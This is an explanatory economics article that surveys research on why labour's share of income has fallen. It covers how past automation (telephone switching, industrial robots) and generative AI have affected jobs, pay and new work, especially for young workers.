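In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists examined the latest fall in the labour share, which had left it 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. Using data on 14 broad sectors, they found that the fall in wages and salaries as a share of output between 2019 and 2024 occurred entirely within sectors. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would higher markups or the growth of superstar firms.

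They also found that the labour share has followed much the same path since the pandemic as it did around recessions before 2000, when it rose during the recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. Some of the present low could therefore be temporary. However, the labour share did not rise again late in the expansions that followed the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

There is also a dispute over who gained from the fall in labour's share. Econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* quotes figures showing that since the end of 2019, hourly wages have risen 3 percent after inflation and profits 50 percent. The think tank ITIF replies in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) that little of this reached shareholders as cash. Net dividends and interest payments grew 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 72 percent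 for the income of households and government, and firms kept most of the extra profit to reinvest. But retained profit still belongs to shareholders and usually raises the value of their shares. ITIF's reply also concerns only how firms used their profits, so it does not refute the fall in labour's share.

Output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The timing gives reason to doubt that AI explains both this growth and the record-low labour share. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains began before AI could have caused them. The labour share had also been falling for about two decades before firms began to use generative AI.

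## What happened to jobs and pay where machines were adopted

National figures can't cleanly separate automation from the other causes of a falling labour share. A more direct approach is to compare places, industries or firms that adopted a particular machine with similar ones that did not.

### The end of the local telephone operator

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own local calls by turning a dial, and most smaller cities that adopted it changed over all at once.

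In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 smaller cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching before the 1940 census with nearly 2,600 that did not. Larger cities adopted it first because manual switching became very expensive as a network grew, so the comparison allows for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

The 50 to 80 percent fall that followed covers only operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that telephone companies mostly hired. People still had to handle long-distance calls and enquiries, and those jobs went mainly to older, more experienced women. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators nationwide in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of them in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940.

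Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to learn what became of them. Matching census records by name usually fails for women who marry, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

Without a changeover, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than these other women to be working as operators ten years later. A changeover cut this gap by 8 points, or about a third. Few of the affected operators found other work in the telephone industry. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

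Operators who were still working ten years later were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of former operators in other cities. This figure understates the loss in earnings because it leaves out the women who had stopped working. It is based on typical pay for each occupation, since the census did not record individual wages until 1940.

### The young women who came next

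The next generation of young women was about as likely to have a job as before, but the jobs were different:

| Change after a city adopted mechanical switching | Working women aged 16–20 | Working women aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were telephone operators | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Share in restaurant work | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Share who were typists or secretaries | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
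| Typical pay of their occupations | −1.9% | −0.2% |

Secretaries earned about as much as operators, and restaurant workers earned less. Automation therefore did not lead to better-paid work for these women, at least in the short run. The older women mostly found similar work, and many of the younger ones did somewhat worse.

The productivity effect can hardly explain why employment held up. Telephone companies usually raised their prices after adopting mechanical switching, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Mechanical switching therefore looks like a so-so technology for customers, yet other employers hired the women whom telephone companies no longer took on.

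Feigenbaum and Gross think new work is the best explanation. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Restaurant work did not show this pattern. The stenographer's job was new to the town, though the task was familiar, so "new work" has a looser meaning here than when it refers to job titles that have just entered the census index.

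The evidence that employment held up is also imprecise. Operators had made up only a small share of young women's jobs, and the estimates cannot quite rule out, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. They also cannot rule out a 10 percent change in young women's wages. In cities where the Depression began most severely, employment did fall after a changeover, so other employers may absorb displaced workers only when demand is strong enough.

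### Robots in American regions

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly, without a human operator. Statistics on robots generally cover whole industries in whole countries, so researchers have to estimate how many each region has:

Exposure to robots = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per worker in that industry)

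Suppose car makers add 100 robots per thousand workers, and 5 percent of a region's workers make cars. If no other local industry adds robots, the region's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. An American industry's own troubles might lead it both to buy robots and to cut jobs. To reduce this problem, they used the growth in robots in the same industries in Europe, which was ahead of the United States in adopting them.

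One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a region's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a region with no exposure to robots. About six jobs were lost per robot. Some of the lost jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, because people who lose jobs or pay spend less locally.

A comparison between regions misses any benefit that all regions share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to add these benefits back, and estimated a smaller national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, with wages falling 0.42 percent for each additional robot per thousand workers. These national figures depend on the model as well as the data. The United States added only about one robot per thousand workers from 1993 to 2007, so the estimated total fall in the national employment rate was about 0.2 percentage points.

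The most exposed regions had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results did not depend on the car industry. Spending on other machinery and information technology did not have the same negative effects. This supports the distinction between machines that take over tasks and machines that help people do their existing ones.

### Robots across countries and in Germany

Other robot studies found much smaller losses, or none:

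| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | American regions, 1990–2007 | About 6 fewer per robot locally | 0.77% lower locally for each robot per thousand workers |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant fall in total, but a smaller share for low-skilled workers | Higher, according to an early version |
| Dauth and colleagues | German regions, 1994–2014 | 1.7 fewer per robot in manufacturing, 2.0 more elsewhere | No significant change overall |

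Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, and found that they also lowered the prices of what industries produced. To separate the effect of robots from other reasons for growth, they relied on the fact that industries whose workers did many tasks that robots could take over were likely to buy more robots.

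This design can show what happens inside an industry, but not what happens in the shops and service firms around its factories. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) found in *Robots at Work?* that the results also depend heavily on which industries are compared. They argue for comparing only manufacturing and mining industries with one another, because these differ less in other ways. A car factory and a school, for instance, differ in much more than their use of robots.

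The German results are harder to reconcile with the American ones because Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) followed Acemoglu and Restrepo's method in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Across 402 regions, they found that robots replaced manufacturing jobs but new service jobs made up for them. Neither the estimated loss of 1.7 manufacturing jobs per robot nor the gain of 2.0 service jobs is statistically significant on its own, but the estimate for total employment is precise enough to rule out the loss of six jobs per robot found in American regions.

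Nearly all the new jobs were in services that businesses buy from other businesses, including information technology, cleaning and security. Car makers with more robots may have needed more of these services because they were producing more. But some of the jobs may only have been reclassified. If a factory hands its cleaning to a contractor, statisticians count the cleaners' jobs under services instead of manufacturing, though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues suggest that automation may have encouraged this outsourcing.

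### Why Germany differed from the United States

One likely reason is that German workers have more protection. Dauth and colleagues found that job losses in manufacturing were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. A firm has more reason to find other work for people whose tasks a robot takes over if dismissing them is costly.

Exports are another plausible reason. The growth in service jobs came from regions where car makers adopted robots, and Germany exports many of its cars. If robots help a German factory win foreign customers, Germany gains jobs, and any losses occur in a rival's country, where German regional data would not show them.

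A country's capacity for innovation may matter too. Pissarides and co-authors compared thirteen countries and found that robots generally complemented workers where this capacity was strong and replaced them much more where it was weak. This is as we would expect from the new-task account, but innovative countries also differ from the others in their schools, exports and labour laws.

These explanations are compatible, and two countries are too few to choose between them. But the contrast makes it hard to argue that robots have one fixed effect on employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for either result.

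### Firms that bought more machines

Many studies of individual firms find that firms that adopt new machines hire more people. Autor and colleagues cite two of these studies as prominent exceptions to the link between new technology and a falling labour share.

The first study, by Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues in 2021, concerns an American tax break called bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct more of the cost of new equipment from their taxable profits straight away. Industries with long-lasting equipment benefit most, because they would otherwise spread the deduction over many years. Curtis and colleagues compared factories in those industries with those in industries that gained less. The tax break raised investment and employment, but not wages or productivity.

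The second study, by Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri, concerns Finnish manufacturers that applied for government subsidies to buy advanced technology. The researchers used the text of officials' reports on the applications to find firms that won subsidies and firms that had similar plans but did not. The winners bought more technology and hired more people than the others, and the mix of skills in their workforces did not change.

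These results challenge the idea that technology generally favours educated workers. If new machines made graduates relatively more valuable, the Finnish firms should have employed a larger share of them. Hirvonen and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between making the same product more cheaply and making a new one. The firms mostly used the technology to make new products, so they needed more of every kind of worker.

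The evidence against displacement is weaker, because neither policy targeted machines that replace people. A factory can use a tax break to replace an old lathe with a better one, and that kind of upgrade tends to increase the demand for labour. The subsidies and tax breaks also lowered firms' costs directly, which could help them grow regardless of what they bought.

A firm can also hire more people even when machines take over tasks. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 percent more and employed about 10 percent more people, so they used roughly 8 to 12 percent fewer workers per unit of output. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The task model predicts this pattern when the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

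The firms that bought robots were already performing better than others, so some of their growth might have happened anyway. This is less of a problem in the American and Finnish studies, because a policy changed the cost of investing for some firms but not others.

### When adopters take sales from their rivals

Even a perfect comparison between firms can give the wrong answer about an industry. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people to make 100 chairs a month. Four of them buy robots and now need only 70 workers for every 100 chairs. They cut their prices and sell 160 chairs each. Customers buy 6 percent more chairs in total, but the other six firms lose sales:

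| | Chairs per firm, before | Chairs per firm, after | Workers per firm, before | Workers per firm, after | All workers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms with robots | 100 | 160 | 100 | 112 | 448 |
| Six firms without robots | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 420 |
| Whole industry | 1,000 in total | 1,060 in total | 1,000 in total | | 868 |

Every firm that adopted robots has 12 percent more workers, but the industry as a whole has 13 percent fewer. Employment grew by 42 percentage points more in firms with robots than in firms without them, and 30 points of that gap come from jobs lost at the firms without robots.

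If the robot firms still sold 160 chairs each, total sales would have to rise by about 19 percent, instead of 6 percent, for the industry to keep all 1,000 jobs. So whether automation adds jobs to an industry depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo reported in 2020 that only 598 of 55,390 French manufacturing firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but that these accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. The adopters hired more people, while production workers became a smaller share of their staff. Employment fell at their competitors, and the overall effect of adoption on industry employment was negative. Koch and colleagues likewise found substantial job losses at Spanish firms without robots.

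In the French study, automation also accounts for at least some of the shift towards superstar firms, which are large and have low labour shares. The adopters were already large and grew faster than their rivals, while labour's share of their value added fell. As they took over more of the market, the industry's labour share fell by more than the changes within individual firms would explain.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in another French study, which covered a wider range of automation equipment from 1994 to 2015. They found that this equipment increased employment in plants, firms and industries, even among unskilled industrial workers. The industry-level gain, though, was clear only in industries facing international competition. In the chair example, if the six firms without robots were all abroad, domestic employment would rise from 400 to 448,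 and French statistics would not include the jobs lost abroad.

The two studies cover different machines and years, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they are good reason not to treat hiring by adopters as evidence about total employment. The regional studies avoid part of this problem because they count jobs at every firm in an area, but they still leave out jobs at rival firms in other regions.

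### Which workers bear the loss

Automation can affect workers with similar skills very differently, even when its average effect is small. Dauth and colleagues followed individual German manufacturing workers and found that robots barely changed their average earnings. Workers who stayed at the same plant gained, often by moving to better-paid occupations with less routine work. Those who had to change plants or industries, or leave manufacturing, lost substantial earnings and did not easily recover.

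Robots had similar effects on workers with and without a university education. Managers and technical scientists gained, while machine operators lost. In this case, a worker's tasks and the chance to stay with an employer mattered more than a degree.

German firms reduced manufacturing employment mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing existing workers. In the regions most exposed to automation, more young people started their careers in services, and more chose university over vocational training. They may therefore do better in the long run than the loss of factory jobs suggests.

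Among American telephone operators, by contrast, older women already in the job lost the most, and the next generation adjusted more easily. Older and long-serving workers also lost the most in the Netherlands, where James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues compared workers at firms that made large investments in automation with workers at firms that did so later. Workers already at the automating firms lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings over five years, mostly because they spent time out of work. Public benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

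Anders Humlum used a model and data on Danish firms and workers to estimate that industrial robots had raised average real wages across the economy by 0.8 percent but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 percent. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones had more time to move into technical occupations where pay was rising.

Losing a long-held job can reduce a worker's earnings by far more than these averages. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's 1993 study followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Years later, they were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Those workers mostly lost their jobs in a severe industrial decline, when many others nearby were also looking for work, so the figure is probably too high for a typical worker whose employer automates. The Dutch losses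 were much smaller partly because most workers at automating firms kept their jobs, and the average includes them.

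## Whether AI is creating new work as fast as it displaces existing work

The evidence of job openings lost to generative AI is stronger than the evidence of new work created by it, partly because new work is harder to count. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have about four years of data on it, compared with decades for robots. Total employment in the United States has kept growing since then, but young people are finding less work in the occupations where AI can do the most. Jobs building or using AI have also appeared, and some pay well.

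### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while home health aides are not.

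Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and 16 percent, but used a different method.

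Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The losses among young workers hardly affect the totals, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and only 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations. The missing jobs amount to little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the data.

Firms mostly made the adjustment by hiring fewer young people, much as German manufacturers did when they bought robots. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere, so departures do not explain the gap. Some young people have found other work, including in jobs that do not pay better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly update for October 2026 shows that employment of home health aides has grown faster among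 workers aged 22 to 25 than in any other age group.

Whether AI does a task itself or helps a person do it also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes estimates of how often Claude is used in each way. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where Claude did the task itself one standard deviation more often. Using Claude to help a person had no clear link with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The task model predicts this kind of difference, while a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

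### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet are among those who have proposed this as another explanation for the fall in hiring. Others point to remote work, which may make it harder for firms to train beginners, or to the damage that the pandemic did to education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed, taking account of each explanation in turn:

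| What the comparison takes into account | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

*Difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.*

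Interest rates make almost no difference in the first sample and little in the second. The test is imperfect because it measures sensitivity to interest rates using rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries. The role of remote work is more contested. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

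Controlling for education makes the largest difference. It halves the gap in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, and none of the four estimates that include education is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case comparing equally educated occupations removes part of AI's own effect. Or something else may have hurt recent graduates, and the gap is being wrongly attributed to AI. But trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation, because exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers relative to less exposed ones.

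The timing also makes it harder to attribute the losses to AI. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when people could do office work from home. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and came before ChatGPT, while the other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, so it can't explain the later losses, but a slower change that began before ChatGPT could.

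The choice of exposure measure matters less. Under five other measures, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 percent. But all of these measures rate similar kinds of office work as most exposed, so none can separate the effect of AI from that of another shock to the same occupations.

A more serious problem is that government surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey and 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. The survey estimate is imprecise, but the top of its 95 percent range is only 5.5 points. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. The payroll data are good evidence that young people lost ground at these firms, but they probably overstate the national loss.

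### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposure measures identify jobs that AI could affect, but they don't show which firms use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for adopters in online résumés and job advertisements, counting firms that had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into their work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the about 281,000 American firms in the data had done so. These adopters were mostly large and employed about 16 percent of the workers.

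From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9 percent relative to the other firms. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. The junior losses came mainly from slower hiring, in line with the payroll data, and were larger in occupations more exposed to AI.

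The fall in junior employment at adopting firms began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over. If those expectations were too high, some of the jobs could come back. An unrelated shock to large firms could also explain the early date. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one such shock, rising interest rates, and found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms was unusually sensitive to it.

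A Danish study, by contrast, found that using chatbots had no effect on workers' pay or hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, software development, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

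Early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This directly challenges the idea that AI caused the fall, but does not disprove it. If firms cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, those that have not yet adopted it may also cut back.

A likely reason the American and Danish results differ is that the studies define an adopter differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring somebody to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, but that does not explain the difference because the American losses had appeared by mid-2024.

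French evidence is partly consistent with both. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

A firm's headcount can stay the same because job gains offset job losses. Hampole and colleagues studied American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. As Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise their results, firms needed less labour for work AI could do, but became more productive and hired people for other work, so total headcount changed little. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect roughly cancelled the displacement effect, although the workers who gained may not have been the ones who lost.

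### Unemployment and pay in 2026

If AI were keeping many recent graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen by the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in June, July and August, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

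These results are compatible with fewer openings in exposed occupations, because a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop counts as employed. Unemployment figures can therefore rule out a large shortage of jobs, but not a decline in the quality of the jobs graduates get.

The ADP data show little sign of an effect on pay. Among young people starting a new job, real base pay was not clearly linked to AI exposure. Among workers of every age who stayed at the same firm, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

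Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about jobs and pay. In their study for the investment firm Apollo, they found that AI use had no detectable effect on employment but lowered real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations by 6.7 percent after 2023. The wage effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners. This pattern is odd for a technology that mostly affects better-paid office work, so something else may have slowed pay at the bottom in those years.

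### Call centres

Call centres are a good test because chatbots can do much of the work and the industry is large. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries.

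Many of the people who leave call centres do not move into better-paid work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8 percent went into technical support, software, data or customer success (helping clients get more from a product), and median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent in these moves. These patterns show that the growth of better-paid office work does little for most call-centre workers in the same country, but they do not measure the effect of AI, because people leave call centres for many reasons.

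Employment looks healthier in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call-centre work. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the national industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7 percent to 1.68 million.

The two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict. The Philippine count includes people who do other office work for foreign clients, and a country can gain jobs even if the total number worldwide falls. AI may also help firms move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software handles differences in language. If so, some of the Philippine jobs moved there from richer countries.

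Neither total isolates the effect of AI, because nobody knows how many people call centres would have hired without it. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. At that rate, a firm needs 15 percent more enquiries to keep the same number of staff. Cheaper service might attract that much extra business in a country still winning contracts, but it is less likely to do so worldwide. American proposals to discourage firms from sending call-centre work abroad could slow Philippine hiring regardless of AI.

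### When AI changes the expertise a job needs

The histories of bookkeepers and stock clerks suggest that pay depends on the hardest task that machines leave to people. AI could therefore raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. At a computer help desk, for example, staff answer common questions and diagnose unusual faults. If AI answers the common questions, the staff spend their time on faults, so fewer beginners can do the job and it should pay more. If AI diagnoses the faults and gives the staff instructions, almost anyone can do the job, and pay should fall.

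There is some evidence that AI opens jobs to people with less expertise. In the customer-support study, less experienced workers gained the most. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially to jobs in IT support and office support that require no formal qualification. Chatbot users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People often change occupation because somebody offers them more money, so AI may have caused little of this difference. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that these moves were too rare to raise the average pay of chatbot users.

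American job advertisements suggest that AI is removing simple tasks from junior jobs rather than letting beginners do expert work. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs. If AI were making expert work easy enough for beginners, tasks that senior staff used to do should have moved into junior jobs, but they have not measurably done so. The loss of simple tasks is also consistent with the fall in junior hiring.

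If that were the whole explanation, though, the young people firms still hire should be earning more, and there is no general sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that firms are slow to adjust pay. Researchers cannot yet use the data to distinguish between these possibilities.

Doing simple tasks is also the way many beginners learn a job. A firm that gives all of these tasks to AI saves money now but trains fewer people who could later do the difficult work. If other firms do the same, experienced workers may become scarcer and better paid, while fewer people get the chance to gain that experience.

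### How many new AI jobs there are

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of it. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) takes these figures from research by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. They don't establish that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed, because they rest on about 75 people who reported new jobs and 38 who reported lost ones, and on those people's own beliefs about the cause. The count of lost jobs also leaves out people who never got an interview because a firm had stopped hiring.

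*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that employment in AI-related roles has grown 19 percent since November 2022, against 3 percent in all other roles. The figures come from Revelio's tracker, which counts job titles in online profiles. Both authors hold positions at micro1, a company that supplies people to train AI systems. Fast growth from a small base can still add few jobs. If one job in a hundred was AI-related in 2022, growth of 19 percent added only about 0.2 percent to total employment. Some of the growth may also come from people who added "AI" to the title of a job they already had.

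Much of the new work is done under existing job titles. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with no AI initiative said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 percent at workplaces with one. The tasks included drafting material with AI, checking what it produced and fitting it into the way the office worked. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of chatbots.

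These are new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, and a count of job titles would miss them. But Humlum and Vestergaard have so far found no gain in earnings, even among workers who had taken on new AI tasks.

### Building AI pays more than using it

Employers do advertise higher pay for AI skills. In the study of 53 million American job advertisements described earlier, Koll and colleagues found that jobs asking for any new skill, AI-related or not, offered 4.4 percent more than other jobs in the same occupation, industry and county in the same year. The difference fell to 2.3 percent in a stricter comparison that also allowed pay in each combination of occupation, industry and county to follow its own path over time. Jobs that asked for four or more new skills offered about 10 percent more.

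Skills for building AI tools came with about 9 percent more pay, and skills for using them with about 4 percent. On a $60,000 salary, that is $5,400 and $2,400. The difference fits the idea that employers pay for scarce abilities, because far more people can learn to use an AI tool than to build one. If so, the premium for using AI tools is also more likely to fade as use spreads. The advertisements end in 2024, so they cannot show whether it has faded.

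Jobs that call for using AI advertise higher pay, but the Danish study found that chatbot users earned no more than before. The two studies measure different things. Koll and colleagues compared jobs, and an employer who asks for AI skills may also want someone who is more capable in other ways. The Danish study followed the same people over time, and most of them began using a chatbot in a job they already had.

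Besides highly paid software developers, AI companies pay large numbers of people to write examples for their systems and grade the answers. Esposito and Zhang cite a report that one supplier pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $135 each. A year of pay at that rate would cover about 21,000 jobs at average American pay. This is a substantial new kind of work, but a tiny share of a labour market with well over 100 million jobs.

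Similarly, AI projects on the freelance platforms that Esposito and Zhang describe have larger budgets than comparable projects because they take more hours, but their hourly rates are no higher.

### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Even if AI eventually creates as much work as it removes, official statistics could show a loss for years. Esposito and Zhang give the example of a software business that uses AI to answer customers' questions. The business already has a product, customers and a queue of requests, so it can cut staff time as soon as the system works well enough. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find customers and arrange sales. The entrepreneur may do this work without pay, and appears in payroll data only after the business starts paying wages. New job titles take even longer to reach the census index.

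Esposito and Zhang compare AI with computers. By 1998, American firms that had hired their first worker in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people, about 42 percent of everyone on a payroll. Firms already operating before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people than at the start of the period. Much of this would have happened without computers, because old firms close and new ones open in every period. The totals include jobs at new restaurants as well as new software companies, and Esposito and Zhang accept that these figures do not identify an effect of technology.

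A comparison of 84 industries is more informative. Using patents for automation, they estimated what happened to employment in industries that were more exposed to it:

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
| Firms that entered in 1977 or later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

*Change in employment that goes with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors in brackets.*

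Older firms appear to have lost jobs first and newer firms to have added them later, but only the early loss is statistically clear. The later gain could easily be zero, and even if the estimate is right, it replaced less than two thirds of the extra jobs that older firms had lost after 20 years. The history is therefore better evidence that losses can come first than that new work makes up for them.

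### No clear effect on either side by early 2026

Esposito and Zhang made a similar comparison for AI, using official data on 72 American industries from late 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs overall, as they normally do, and no faster than in the three years before. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost an extra 1.1 percent of their 2019 employment at these workplaces, but the standard error is 1.9, so the difference could well be due to chance. New workplaces did not add more jobs in more exposed industries either.

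This could mean that AI has had no effect on employment in either direction, or that the effects are still too small to see. Esposito and Zhang built a model that assumes AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and the initial effort of starting a new project falls by 25 percent. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours never fall more than 0.23 percent below their starting level. The data rule out the sudden version, but nobody could detect the gradual one in industry totals.

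In the model, paid hours may not fully recover, because people may choose to work less as they become richer. When Esposito and Zhang assumed a stronger tendency to do so, paid hours were still about half a percent below their starting level after 15 years, although people consumed more.

Two studies from 2026 found early signs of growth in new businesses. Marchesi and Tang found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help most with starting a business. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found an increase of about 20 percent in industries more exposed to AI, and the new firms were smaller. More firms need not mean many more jobs, especially if AI allows founders to run them without staff.

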